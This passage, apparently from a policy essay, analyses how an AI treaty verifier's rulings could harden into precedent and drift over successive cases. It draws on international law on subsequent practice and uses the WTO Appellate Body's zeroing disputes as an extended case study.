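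Another reply is that the worst results come from old models. This is largely true of the insurance test. Its researchers chose models with little or no training beyond the initial stage because they were testing the idea that a large amount of text is enough. Larger models agreed better with people, so agreement has probably improved since. By December 2026 newer models had replaced all those in the insurance test, the Polish exam and Posner and Saran's first study, so these results cannot establish what current systems would do. The right-to-water test used GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also have successors, but it is recent enough to be a warning. Its best score was 58 per cent, although it included only the smaller "Flash" version of Gemini 3.

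Better models should be less sensitive to wording and make fewer errors when the text settles the question. They may not be better at interpreting terms that negotiators deliberately left ambiguous as a compromise, because the parties never agreed on a meaning, but they could learn to report that. Greater capability also does not remove the slant in the training data, although a more capable model might be better at distinguishing a treaty record from a blog post.

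The most practical reply is to restrict what the verifier reads. States could cut it off from the internet and give it only authenticated records, such as the treaty in all its official languages, the negotiating history and decisions of the parties. The IAEA's in-house chatbot already runs offline. This would stop a state from planting documents for the verifier to find during a case, and it would let every party see which sources were available.

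Giving a model only the treaty text would not erase what it learned in training. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, the models saw only the contract, and about two-thirds of their success still came from general expectations about such deals. Those expectations were mostly right for commercial contracts, where parties tend to want ordinary terms. For a treaty, they would come from whatever the model had learned about how states behave, including the arguments of the states that publish most.

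Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the parties to a contract could include a "Choice of Model" clause naming the model that will fill its gaps. States could do the same in a treaty and freeze a particular version, which would protect it from interpretations planted in later training data. They could also test the model on hundreds of invented cases before signing, and reject it if they disliked the answers. But a frozen model would gradually become outdated, because its training data would not cover later technologies or disputes. States would have to negotiate again to replace it, and by then each government could check which candidate favoured its own reading.

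## How does a series of rulings become a body of rules?

If an AI verifier misreads a treaty once, it harms one state in one case. The harm spreads if the verifier repeats the reading and governments begin to plan around it. International law has no general doctrine of binding precedent, and even a judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the states in the case. Lawyers nevertheless look for the law in earlier rulings. Jacob writes in *Precedents* that referring to previous cases is all but inevitable in practice, and that many in the profession are deeply uneasy about this.

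### From one dispute to a rule

*Judicialization and the Construction of Governance* (Stone Sweet, 1999) describes how rulings can turn into rules that nobody planned. As an invented example, suppose two neighbouring states agree that each will keep only as much anthrax culture as its vaccine makers need.

1. One state's plant changes its methods, and the neighbour decides that the plant now holds too much. The two governments read the same words differently and cannot settle the matter themselves.
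2. They ask an outsider to decide. Either might lose, but both expect to win some disputes over the years, and both would rather keep the agreement than end it.
3. The outsider has to name a loser without seeming biased. It can look for a result that both sides will tolerate. If one would accept any limit above 30 litres and the other any limit below 40, a limit of 35 will probably hold. It can also give reasons, based on rules that existed before the dispute.
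4. The reasons apply more widely than the result. "This plant may keep 35 litres" concerns one plant, but "a plant may keep what it uses in six months" concerns every plant. An outsider who ignored its own reason in the next case would look arbitrary, so it treats like cases alike.
5. Both governments quote the six-month rule in later disputes and adjust their stocks to avoid new ones. By then managers have planned their production around the rule, and dropping it would be expensive.

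Stone Sweet says that for rulings to become a body of rules, the parties must believe they are better off with an outsider to settle their disputes than without one, and the outsider must understand that its decisions will guide later ones. The parties can also block the process by refusing to hand over a dispute or to comply with the result. He suggests that in some Cold War conflicts, the rivals would not delegate at all.

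Stated reasons also help rulings become precedent. The IAEA Board's decisions on South Korea, Egypt and Iran never led to guidelines on non-compliance, likely because a vote or a chair's summary contains little legal argument that could be applied to the next case. An AI verifier would probably have to give reasons, because governments would demand them as protection against opaque decisions. Later rulings could then draw on those reasons.

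Venzke (2011), in *The Role of International Courts as Interpreters and Developers of the Law*, argues that each authoritative application of a treaty helps to make the law, because words get their meaning from use, an idea he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. An inspectorate might reply that it only finds a treaty's meaning and never makes rules, much as the International Court of Justice insisted in 1996 that it "cannot legislate". Venzke thinks this is a myth that courts have an interest in maintaining, because their legitimacy depends on it. He also thinks that a lack of dispute more often makes a rule clear than results from its clarity.

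The point about borderline cases does not depend on this theory of language. When the text does not settle whether a plant may keep 35 litres, the ruling does, and the next plant manager will consult it.

Venzke thinks judges are constrained, because a ruling has to be accepted by other lawyers as a plausible continuation of earlier ones, and later judges may reject it. But a body can gain influence beyond the powers that states delegate to it. Venzke's *Understanding the Authority of International Courts and Tribunals* describes authority as the ability to set reference points that other participants can hardly escape, and treats delegated powers as only its starting point. A verifier with a purely advisory role could therefore still shape what the treaty means in practice.

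### Precedent among investment tribunals

Investment arbitration is a good test of this account because its tribunals are temporary and no court of appeal keeps their rulings consistent. Foreign investors bring claims against governments, often under the rules of the World Bank Group's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). The parties usually appoint three arbitrators for a single case, and the award binds only those parties.

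Tribunals follow earlier awards. In *Saipem v. Bangladesh* (2007), the arbitrators said that earlier decisions did not bind them, but that they had a duty to adopt the solutions of a consistent series of cases unless there were compelling reasons not to. Lawyers prepare for this by spending time and effort collecting helpful authorities and distinguishing or refuting unhelpful ones, a practice that Charlotin's *Authorities in International Dispute Settlement* (2021) describes as essentially the same before every international court and tribunal.

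One series of awards filled a gap that states had left deliberately. ICSID can hear only disputes about an "investment", a word the drafters of its convention chose not to define. In 2001 the tribunal in *Salini v. Morocco* looked for four features: a contribution by the investor, a certain duration, some risk, and a contribution to the host country's development. Later tribunals adopted the list, and some treated it as a set of requirements. In 2007 an arbitrator refused to hear a salvage company's claim against Malaysia, mainly because its work had contributed too little to the country's economy. A review committee annulled that decision in 2009, partly because the arbitrator had overlooked the drafters' choice.

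That correction took eight years, and it came because different people were deciding the cases. Tribunals also disagreed openly over Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. One rejected Argentina's plea of necessity in 2005, and another accepted much of it in 2006 under the same treaty with the United States. Such conflicts are a nuisance for governments and investors, but they show everyone that the question is still open.

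### When silence counts as acceptance

Rulings can also influence later interpretation through the Vienna rules, which require an interpreter to consider subsequent practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what the treaty means. A verifier's findings are not the parties' practice, but if all the parties acted on a finding, or accepted others doing so, their conduct would be relevant to interpreting the treaty. Most governments say nothing about most rulings, so a lot depends on whether their silence counts as acceptance.

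The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted conclusions on this subject in 2018, which were published with a detailed commentary (International Law Commission, 2022). Under these conclusions, an agreement requires a common understanding that the parties "are aware of and accept". Silence may count as acceptance when the circumstances call for some reaction. According to the commentary, courts do not readily infer acceptance from silence, and three cases show the limits they have set.

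- Thailand lost the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia in 1962. Its officials had received a map that put the temple on the Cambodian side, and had not objected within a reasonable time.
- In the Beagle Channel arbitration between Argentina and Chile, Chile had openly governed some disputed islands, and Argentina knew and did not react. Argentina had published maps showing its own view, but the tribunal held that this did not excuse it from objecting to what Chile was doing.
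- Botswana and Namibia disputed an island in the river between them. A joint team of experts had earlier reported on the facts, and nobody objected to its findings. The International Court of Justice did not infer an agreement, because both sides had seen the experts' work as preparation for a political decision.

An AI verifier that only advises is most like the team of experts. If governments describe its findings as a step towards their own decision, they have a good argument that their silence was not acceptance.

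The Human Rights Committee, which monitors a UN covenant on civil and political rights, tried to give its rulings a stronger status. A 2008 draft suggested that its case law, or else states' acquiescence in it, was subsequent practice. The United States and other governments objected, and the committee dropped the idea. The International Law Commission concluded that a state's silence about a pronouncement by such a committee should not be presumed to be acceptance, since governments can't be expected to respond to every one. A state may still have a duty to respond to a pronouncement about its own conduct.

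This conclusion covers bodies of human experts who serve in a personal capacity, so it does not directly apply to an AI verifier. Its reasoning applies even more strongly, though, because a verifier would produce far more pronouncements. Repetition would not necessarily give the verifier's reading more weight either. According to the commentary, the weight of a practice depends on whether and how the parties repeat it, and more than "technical or unmindful" repetition may be needed. Identical findings from one model, however many there are, would be hard to describe as more than that kind of repetition.

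Rulings can carry weight even if the states have not agreed to them. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that it should give "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretation, for the sake of clarity, consistency and legal security, though it was not obliged to follow it. An international organisation's practice can also help to interpret its founding treaty, even when some members opposed that practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention established the OPCW, so if the OPCW's secretariat adopted an AI verifier's readings as its own, those readings might gain some legal weight without the agreement of every party, though less than such an agreement would give them.

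The right to water shows how long this process can take. In 2002, a UN committee interpreted a covenant as including this right. In 2015, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, without a vote, that used the committee's definition. The United States dissociated itself from the paragraph containing the definition, saying that the wording reflected the views of the committee and a UN rapporteur, not an international agreement. In 2018, the Commission could say only that the resolution may refer to an agreement among the parties, depending on whether all of them had accepted the interpretation.

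### What an AI verifier would change

The IAEA Board took more than twenty years to make the four decisions on South Korea, Egypt and Iran, and any government could keep track of them. An AI verifier that checked declarations or chip records might interpret its treaty thousands of times a year. If it published 10,000 reasoned findings, a lawyer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 1,670 hours, roughly a full working year. Many foreign ministries would not pay for that. If they did not object, their silence would mean very little in law, but the findings would still guide every plant manager and laboratory that wanted to avoid trouble.

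Fast rulings make it less likely that anyone will object to one before the verifier has relied on it in the next fifty rulings. The whole cycle does not speed up equally, because governments and companies still need time to change what they do.

In Venzke's account, judges are careful partly because other judges will later assess their work. With a single AI verifier, the same model would also decide the later cases. A model can contradict itself when someone rewords the question, but it does so by accident and leaves no dissenting opinion for a government to quote. Unless states set up a second body to review the findings, they would have nothing like the two awards on Argentina's crisis to show them that a reading was contestable.

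**Access to its own past findings.** Engineers could add the verifier's findings to the documents it searches before answering. This would make its rulings more consistent, a quality the International Court of Justice valued in the Human Rights Committee's work. But the verifier would then retrieve a mistaken finding in every similar case, and it might give its own earlier opinion as much weight as the treaty text.

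Developers might instead train the next version of the model on the findings, which would be the largest supply of worked examples on that treaty. Interpretations learned this way are harder to challenge. A state can ask a tribunal to reject a precedent it has cited, but a model may apply an interpretation it learned in training without citing anything. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call a related risk "interpretive lock-in", in which people reuse a model's output until its first interpretation becomes the default. They give the example of model outputs used as "ground truth" in benchmark datasets. They do not measure how strong the effect is, and nobody appears to have tested it on treaty rulings.

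When an operator replaces a verifier's model, the reading of every vague term could shift on the same day, with no ruling to announce it. Courts also change their minds, but judges normally sign a decision that explains why, and lawyers can date the change. If the new model decided 2 per cent of 10,000 past cases differently, 200 findings would conflict with the verifier's current readings, some of them against states that had already destroyed equipment to comply.

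Before replacing the model, the operator could run old cases through the new one to measure how often their interpretations conflict. Letting the new model read the old findings would reduce conflicts, but partly because it would copy them. Someone has to decide which old interpretations still apply, and by default that would be the operator.

### Could the practice of AI agents guide interpretation?

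A verifier might also learn from other AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses agents that refuse instructions that would breach a treaty, and suggests that the agents' own practice might help guide interpretation. The paper also argues that international law should attribute the agents' actions to the states that deploy them. If the law did so, and every party's agents behaved the same way, their behaviour would start to look like subsequent practice.

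The idea has some appeal because diplomats rarely state a position on borderline cases, whereas agents would deal with them daily and could keep complete records. If the trade agents of all the parties declined to ship a certain kind of laboratory equipment, a verifier would have better evidence of the parties' positions than a few speeches would provide.

The objection is that it is circular to treat the agents' refusals to ship the equipment as evidence that the treaty forbids shipping it. The agents refuse because they already read the treaty that way, and that reading came from their developers or their training.

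Human practice is partly circular too, since officials also act on their own reading of a treaty. But officials in a hundred governments work separately and answer to different ministers, so their agreement is some evidence for that reading. A hundred agents built on three or four models, trained on much of the same text, might agree only because they share a habit of interpretation. If the verifier also used one of those models, it would be relying partly on its own model's readings.

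The parties must be aware of an understanding and accept it. To meet this requirement, governments could review a summary of what their agents had been doing, with the borderline cases marked, and say whether they endorsed it. The agents' record would be useful evidence, but the authority would come from the governments' endorsement.

### Fourteen small steps

A series of rulings can become a body of rules without any ruling being obviously bad. Suppose the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that a vaccine plant cannot justify keeping fifty litres of anthrax culture "or a comparable quantity", and authorised an AI verifier to apply this rule. The verifier can search its earlier findings when it does so.

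The first plant the verifier examines has 47.5 litres, 5 per cent below the agreed figure of 50. The verifier reasonably calls that comparable and finds a violation. The second plant has 45.1 litres, 5 per cent below the first. The search returns the first finding as the closest match, and the verifier decides that the two plants are comparable. If this continues, the smallest quantity that counts as a violation after *n* rulings is 50 × 0.95ⁿ litres.

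| Rulings | Smallest quantity found to be a violation | Share of the agreed figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 litres | 100 per cent |
| 1 | 47.5 litres | 95 per cent |
| 5 | 38.7 litres | 77 per cent |
| 10 | 29.9 litres | 60 per cent |
| 14 | 24.4 litres | 49 per cent |
| 45 | 5.0 litres | 10 per cent |

After fourteen rulings the effective limit has roughly halved. If governments protest only when a single ruling lowers the limit by a tenth or more, they never protest. The reductions even get smaller in litres, from 2.5 in the first ruling to 1.3 in the fourteenth.

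Legally, the parties have probably not agreed to the new limit, because they were not aware of it as a whole. But a company planning a new vaccine plant would still read the latest finding and keep its stock below 24 litres.

The example conveniently assumes, among other things, that the plants come up for ruling in order, each just below the last limit. Stone Sweet's account suggests how that might happen, since plants would adjust to each ruling and many would settle just below the new limit. But a government whose plant had reduced its stock to obey one ruling, and then lost the next case, would be furious even if the limit had moved only slightly. Protests are therefore more likely than the arithmetic suggests, at least from the accused state.

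Another assumption is that only violations count as precedents. If the third plant has 30 litres, the verifier will clear it, because 30 is far from 45. If that clearance also counts as a precedent, a later plant with 31 litres would be closer to a lawful case than to an unlawful one, and the limit would be unlikely to fall below 30. An inspectorate that published reasons only for violations would lose this protection without noticing.

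The drift can also go the other way. If the verifier cleared a series of plants, each with 5 per cent more than the last, fourteen rulings would nearly double the quantity a plant could keep. States worried about weapons would have as much reason to object as vaccine makers have in the first version.

### Telling drift from consistent application

A limit can fall for reasons other than drift. Whether a quantity has a peaceful justification depends on how much vaccine makers need, and better methods might let them work with half as much culture. The verifier could then defend a limit of 24 litres without citing its earlier findings.

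The operator could test this by removing the verifier's earlier findings from the collection and giving it the fourteenth case again. If it still finds a violation, it did not need the precedents to reach that result. If it clears the plant, the limit came from the rulings. The test is less reliable if developers have also trained the model on its findings, because nobody can simply remove what it learned from them.

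The operator could also change the order of the cases. Suppose the verifier finds a violation when a plant's quantity is within 5 per cent of the closest quantity already found unlawful, and the fourteen plants arrive in reverse. The first has 24.4 litres, less than half the agreed figure, and passes, as do the next twelve. Only the last, with 47.5 litres, is within 5 per cent of fifty. The verifier now finds one violation instead of fourteen, although the text and the plants are the same. If the text is applied consistently, the result should not depend on the order in which inspectors visit the plants.

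The simplest remedy is to make the verifier compare every case with the figure the parties agreed. It could still use the reasoning in earlier findings, but never treat those findings as a new starting point. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the limit would stay at 47.5 litres however many cases it decided. This works only if there is an agreed figure. The convention's actual wording, "no justification", contains none, so a verifier applying it would need agreed examples instead, including some of lawful conduct.

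States could also cap how far the limit moves in total. With a cap of 10 per cent, the verifier could make two of the fourteen rulings, which together lower the limit by 9.75 per cent. A third would bring the total to about 14 per cent, so the verifier would have to stop until the states had considered the matter themselves.

Finally, the verifier could report the current effective limit to all the parties every year, next to the original one. A government that would ignore a reduction of 1.3 litres would probably notice that fifty litres had become thirty. But a regular report would also make silence riskier, because the World Trade Organization's appeal tribunal has said that a party's lack of reaction may count as acceptance of a practice if the party knew about it, for example through a notification. To avoid that risk, states could write into the treaty that failing to answer the report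 does not amount to agreement.

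## What happened when WTO members barred their tribunal from adding obligations?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the fullest test of written limits on an interpreter. Its members agree to curb tariffs and other trade barriers, and when it opened in 1995 they gave it a tribunal to settle their disputes. They prohibited the tribunal from adding obligations, told it to accept other reasonable readings in one sensitive field, and kept the power to issue binding interpretations for themselves. By the end of 2019 the United States had decided that these limits had failed and had halted appeals.

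### The limits

When one member complains about another's trade measures, a temporary panel of experts rules first. Until 2019 either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members, three of whom heard each case. Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), any government, including the loser, could block a panel's report. Under the WTO, a report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

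The change made rulings much harder to ignore, but it also removed a check on interpretation, because governments had used the veto against readings they disliked as well as results. Lamp (2025), in *Arrested norm development*, recounts that the European Economic Community saw the problem in 1988. A government with a veto was "both judge and jury in its own case", but a government without one might find itself held to obligations it had never accepted. The negotiators tried to solve this by writing limits into the agreements:

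- Article 3.2 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding provides that rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the agreements. Article 19.2 repeats this for the findings of panels and the Appellate Body.
- Article 17.6(ii) of the Anti-Dumping Agreement deals with duties on goods that foreign companies sell unusually cheaply. If a provision has more than one permissible interpretation, a panel must accept a national authority's decision that rests on one of them.
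- Article IX:2 of the WTO's founding agreement gives the members, acting together, the "exclusive authority" to adopt interpretations, by a three-quarters majority.

Article 3.2 also gives the dispute system a role that is hard to reconcile with the article's prohibition. It calls the system a central element in providing "security and predictability" and directs it to clarify existing provisions under the customary rules of interpretation, which are the Vienna rules. In *"Clarifying" WTO Provisions Through the DSU* (2010), a trade law blogger looked for the origin of the word "clarify" and found very little. Some negotiators foresaw the difficulty. Lamp cites minutes from the 1980s in which delegations remarked that choosing between possible readings always involves making some law.

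### Zeroing

The hardest test of these limits was a dispute about how to calculate dumping margins. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. If dumping harms producers in the importing country, that country may charge a duty up to the dumping margin, the amount by which the normal value exceeds the export price.

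Suppose the normal value is 100 and an exporter makes two sales to the United States, at 90 and 110. Zeroing counts the dumping margin on the second sale as zero instead of −10.

| | Normal value | Export price | Difference | Difference with zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Second sale | 100 | 110 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 0 | 10 |

Without zeroing, the two sales cancel out and there is no margin. Zeroing produces a margin of 10 on sales worth 200, or 5 per cent, so the United States can charge a duty.

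The United States argued that a fair price on one sale does not undo the harm a dumped sale causes. Some countries collect anti-dumping duties on each shipment as it arrives, as the agreement allows. They would charge 10 on the first sale and nothing on the second, which gives the same total as zeroing. Mexico replied that zeroing inflates the margin by treating the second sale as if its price had been 100.

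The Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing, but an authority cannot add up its results without deciding how to treat the negative ones. Article 3.2, which bars rulings from adding to obligations or diminishing rights, did not settle the question. A ban on zeroing would take away a right that the United States believed it had kept, while permission would expose exporters to duties that they believed the agreement ruled out. Each side could therefore argue that the other's reading broke the rule.

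### From one ruling to a general ban

India brought the first successful case, against the European Communities. In March 2001 the Appellate Body ruled that European officials could not use zeroing when they compared average prices model by model. The European Communities, the United States and Canada had all believed the agreement allowed it. Lamp reports that the Europeans were "surprised and concerned" but promised to comply. They also said they would review their other duties and expected other countries to do the same, although the ruling bound only them and India.

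The Anti-Dumping Agreement lets officials compare prices in three ways: averages with averages, individual sales with individual sales, or, in special circumstances, an average normal value with individual export sales. The phrase "all comparable export transactions" appears only in the description of the first method. In a 2004 case about Canadian softwood lumber, the Appellate Body relied on that phrase to conclude that a margin must cover the "product as a whole", and it left open whether the same was true of the other two methods. By 2007 it had extended the ban on zeroing to comparisons of individual sales and to the annual reviews in which the United States sets the final duty. It now based the "product as a whole" requirement on the word "product" itself.

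*Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), the official complaint of the Office of the United States Trade Representative, covers the history of these rulings in ten pages. It is an advocate's document, but its criticism of the later rulings is good. Suppose a country has promised to charge no more than 10 per cent on steel. If "product" always means every shipment taken together, the country could charge 15 per cent on one shipment and 5 per cent on another of equal value, and nobody believes that is allowed. This objection weakens the case for the general ban much more than the case for the original ban, which rested on the word "all".

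WTO panels divided in much the same way. Every panel that had examined model-by-model zeroing by 2008 found that it broke the agreement. But USTR counts five panels, between 2005 and 2019, that disagreed with the Appellate Body's wider rulings. The last, described in the case note *United States—Anti-Dumping Measures Applying Differential Pricing Methodology to Softwood Lumber from Canada*, allowed zeroing under the third method of comparison, but its report never took effect.

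### The deference rule

Five dissenting panels are good evidence that the text had more than one permissible reading, which is the situation Article 17.6(ii) was written for. Teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) describe the rule as a way to stop panels from making decisions "based purely on their own views". US negotiators had treated the rule as a condition for accepting the rest of the Anti-Dumping Agreement, but it did not prevent rulings against zeroing.

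USTR's explanation is that the Appellate Body first worked out its own reading, then rejected the American reading because it led to a different result. If a permissible reading always had to lead to the same result as the tribunal's own, the rule would have no effect.

The text of Article 17.6(ii) gave the Appellate Body a reason to start with its own analysis, because it first requires panels to apply the customary rules of interpretation. Those rules exist to resolve doubt, and an interpreter who expects them to produce one correct answer will seldom report two. The deference rule therefore works only if the interpreter is willing to accept that a text has more than one permissible reading.

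In December 2022, arbitrators hearing an appeal in a dispute between the European Union and Colombia over frozen chips applied the rule differently, concluding that a permissible interpretation need not be the correct or final one. Governments' support for deference has also depended on who was being sued. The European Union had won rulings against American zeroing, but *Multiple Permissible Interpretations in the DS516 Case* (2017) records that it asked for deference under Article 17.6(ii) when China challenged the EU's own anti-dumping methods.

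### "Cogent reasons"

In 1996 the Appellate Body said that earlier reports did not bind later panels, but that panels should take them into account where relevant. In December 2007 a panel hearing Mexico's complaint about American duties on stainless steel used this freedom to refuse to apply the ban on zeroing to annual reviews. It relied on panel reports that the Appellate Body had already reversed.

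Mexico appealed, arguing that the panel had failed its duty by ignoring settled rulings. The European Communities asked the Appellate Body to state that panels were obliged to follow its rulings. Thailand warned that governments would otherwise have to appeal every case, at a cost that would hurt developing countries most. Chile thought panels were expected to follow earlier rulings but not obliged to. The United States cited the prohibition on adding obligations.

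The WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel in April 2008. It reasoned that "security and predictability" implied that, "absent cogent reasons", a tribunal would decide the same legal question the same way in a later case. It said it was "deeply concerned" by the panel's behaviour but did not rule that the panel had failed in its duty.

USTR therefore calls the passage an aside that panels could disregard, and points out that no WTO agreement contains the words "cogent reasons". It also complains that panels increasingly decided cases by consulting earlier reports instead of the treaty texts, which suggests that the passage's legal status made little practical difference. By then, Article 3.2's prohibition on adding obligations directly conflicted with its instruction to provide predictability, and the tribunal itself decided which mattered more.

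In *Chronicle of a crisis foretold*, Miranda and Sánchez Miranda (2023) consider this approach to precedent a larger cause of the crisis than zeroing. They argue that every court makes mistakes, but the Appellate Body left itself no way to correct its own openly. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, can overrule itself when it has a special justification. In Mexico, a binding precedent usually requires either five consistent rulings or a large majority of the Supreme Court, and remarks unnecessary to the decision never become binding.

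One of their examples is the term "public body" in the rules on subsidies. The Appellate Body decided in 2011 that a state-owned company counts as a public body only if it has governmental authority. Selling cheap steel or electricity does not require that authority, so the ruling made it harder to act against subsidies that pass through state-owned companies, particularly in China. The reading is at least doubtful, and later panels followed it.

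The Cato Institute (2019) defends the 2008 statement. It argues that the system could not be predictable if the meaning of an obligation changed from case to case, and that the Appellate Body remained free to reverse itself, with caution. The phrase "cogent reasons" formally allows reversal, but the Appellate Body made little use of that freedom on zeroing, even after several panels had explained their objections at length.

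### Why the members never stepped in

Article IX:2 let the members correct such rulings by adopting binding interpretations. Lamp found that in thirty years they had adopted none, and that nobody had formally proposed one in response to a ruling.

The power's design is partly responsible. A draft from December 1991 gave the members authority to interpret the agreements, with majority voting as the normal procedure. The final text added a three-quarters majority, a recommendation from the responsible council, and a ban on using interpretations to get around the amendment procedure. Andrew Stoler, a senior American negotiator, told Lamp that the United States and some allies feared developing countries would use votes to unwind the deal. The provisions were therefore "drafted in a way to ensure they would not be usable". In practice an interpretation needs even more support, because the members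 avoid contested votes and wait for consensus.

The way governments bargain also made it harder to correct the tribunal. After the 2001 ruling, the European Communities accepted that a court might develop the law, as their own court had done. Canada found that the ruling helped its lumber exporters more than it hurt its steel makers. The United States wanted the ruling reversed, but it believed it had already made concessions in the original negotiations in exchange for zeroing, and it refused to make more.

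Before 2001, opponents of zeroing would have had to offer something in return for a ban. Afterwards they had the ban without conceding anything, and the United States would have had to make concessions to undo it. A Canadian negotiator asked Lamp why Canada would give anything up for "something we already had in our pocket". In 2007 and 2008 the United States proposed an amendment to allow zeroing, and the chair of the talks suggested a compromise that would have allowed it in some circumstances. Many members objected, citing the Appellate Body's rulings. The wider trade negotiations collapsed in July 2008 over agriculture.

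Clarifying the rules before a dispute arose was difficult too. Members came closest to a binding interpretation in 2001, when ministers issued a declaration on patents and public health under intense public pressure. It reaffirmed rights that governments already had, so they gave up little by agreeing to it. Technical committees looked more promising because they met regularly and often agreed. Then, in a 2012 case about tuna labelling, the Appellate Body treated a committee's decision as a later agreement between the parties under the Vienna rules.

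Because the Appellate Body had given legal weight to texts that officials wrote together, the committees became much more cautious about putting anything in writing. Members began to insist on disclaimers, and arguments over wording held up documents whose substance they had already agreed on. A working group of anti-dumping officials stopped producing recommendations and held its last meeting in October 2015. An informal successor could hold discussions only on the understanding that it would produce no documents and keep no minutes.

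### The end of appeals

From 2002, the United States and Chile proposed giving governments more control over rulings, including by letting the two sides in a dispute agree to delete passages. Other members feared that powerful countries would press weaker ones to remove inconvenient reasoning. They also underestimated how angry the United States was. A former US official told Lamp that the "notion that the United States would walk was never taken seriously".

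Appointments to the Appellate Body required consensus, so any one government could block them. The United States first declined to renominate its own members, then blocked the reappointment of a member from another country, and finally blocked all new appointments. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to hear a case. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to appeal to a tribunal that cannot hear the case, which leaves the panel's report without effect.

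USTR published its complaint two months later. It accused the Appellate Body of filling gaps with rules that members had never agreed to, and objected to Americans having to obey "three individuals sitting in Geneva". It pointed out that other members had brought 155 disputes against the United States, and that up to about 90 per cent of those pursued had led to a finding against it. That figure proves little, because governments mostly sue when they expect to win. Kucik, in *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva*, calculates that the United States lost 89 per cent of the disputes against it, compared with an average of 92 per cent for all members.

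In March 2020, 16 members, among them the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and Mexico, agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitration. The arbitrators in the frozen chips case worked under this arrangement. A draft reform text of February 2024 would have let a working group of members recommend that panels stop treating a particular reading as persuasive, without agreeing on a replacement. But the recommendation would have required consensus, so a government that benefited from the reading could have blocked it.

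Lamp sketches a stronger remedy. During a case, a judge or a party could send a disputed question to the whole membership, which would choose among several readings by ranked voting. The winning reading would apply to that dispute but would become a general rule only with a three-quarters majority. He considers this unrealistic because members dislike voting.

In December 2024 the United States proposed a binding interpretation of the exceptions that let members restrict trade for security reasons, though thirty years earlier it had helped make such interpretations almost impossible. The Appellate Body was still out of action when Lamp's article appeared in April 2025. In July 2026 members were still debating how the WTO should take decisions, and South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) sorted their proposals into four groups by their effect on the consensus rule.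 Adopting a binding interpretation still required the support of three-quarters of the members.

### The case for the Appellate Body

Most members did not share the American view that the Appellate Body had ignored its limits. India, Brazil and Japan welcomed the first zeroing ruling, and the European Communities and Canada changed their practice. In the 2008 case, Mexico, the European Communities, Japan and Thailand asked the Appellate Body to give precedent more weight than it did. The 16 members that set up the arbitration system chose to keep appeals, though they could have returned to single-stage rulings.

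The texts also made the tribunal's job difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* summarises the arguments of the body's defenders, including that the agreements are vague, resources are scarce and treaty interpretation always involves flexibility. A panel must rule on zeroing even if the agreement is silent, so if the members leave the question open, one side wins by default. The disputes did not drive members away, since by July 2020 they had filed nearly 600 requests for consultations, according to testimony to the Senate Finance Committee (2020).

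Many of the governments that praised the zeroing rulings gained from them, so wide acceptance is weaker evidence that the rulings were legally correct than it appears. The defence is more convincing on the general point that a tribunal told to clarify unclear rules will sometimes have to supply a meaning, and least convincing on Article 17.6(ii), in which the members had told the tribunal what to do when a text allowed two readings.

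The Appellate Body also broke a clearly worded limit. Its rules said that "in no case" should an appeal last more than 90 days. It mostly complied until 2011, then routinely missed the deadline without consulting the parties, and some appeals took more than a year. The members had set no consequence for lateness, and the tribunal had more work than it could finish in time.

### What carries over to an AI verifier

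States could hold an AI verifier to a deadline or a page limit, because software can count days and pages. But the verifier would have to interpret the treaty to know whether it was breaking a prohibition on adding obligations. In the fine-tuning case, the laboratory would call adding the two runs together a new obligation, while a rival state would say it was part of the original bargain. The verifier would have to choose one reading before it could report a total, as an official calculating a dumping margin must.

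A deference rule might work better with an AI verifier than it did at the WTO, because states could control the order of the questions. They could have one system judge whether the accused state's reading is permissible before any system has offered a reading of its own. Before signing, they could also test this on cases that treaty lawyers agree are open and count how often the system accepts each side's reading, which nobody could do with the members of the Appellate Body. The danger is that a model might settle on one meaning for an open term, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse. It would then make the same mistake as the Appellate Body, and a deference rule would again have no effect.

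Changing the interpreter would not change how governments behave. Once a verifier had ruled, the states that gained from its reading could keep the benefit without conceding anything, and any state that wanted the ruling reversed would have to offer them something. Delegates to technical meetings would also have reason to stop writing things down if the verifier searched their papers for signs of agreement. States could reduce that risk by listing the documents that count as evidence of the parties' intentions and excluding committee papers unless the committee says otherwise.

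The WTO differs from a likely AI verifier in several ways. Its rulings could lead to authorised trade retaliation, so an AI system that only advised governments would probably provoke less anger. WTO members could in principle trade a concession on anti-dumping for one on farm goods, while parties to a treaty on a single subject have less to exchange. Two states with their own treaty could correct a ruling without building a coalition, but the state that had gained from the ruling could veto the correction.

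The United States could stop the Appellate Body because its members served fixed terms and replacing them required consensus. An AI verifier has no term of office, so by default it would keep issuing findings however many governments objected. States could set a term by requiring every party to renew the verifier's mandate every few years. Any one party could then stop the verifier by refusing, as the United States did with the Appellate Body. That refusal ended appeals for all members on every subject, including the many that nobody had complained about.

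## Could states hold an AI verifier to strict construction?

The WTO's members barred their tribunal from adding obligations, but outside anti-dumping cases they gave it only the Vienna rules for handling a text with two plausible readings. Strict construction is a rule for such texts. A verifier bound by it reads obligations no more widely than the text clearly requires, so the accused state wins if doubt remains. The idea is centuries old, and the treaty governing the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, requires the court's judges to follow it.

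### Ways to write the instruction

The oldest version of strict construction is the maxim *in dubio mitius*, roughly "when in doubt, the milder". *In Dubio Mitius* (2021) defines it as the rule that interpreters in doubt about a provision should adopt the reading that imposes the less demanding obligation.

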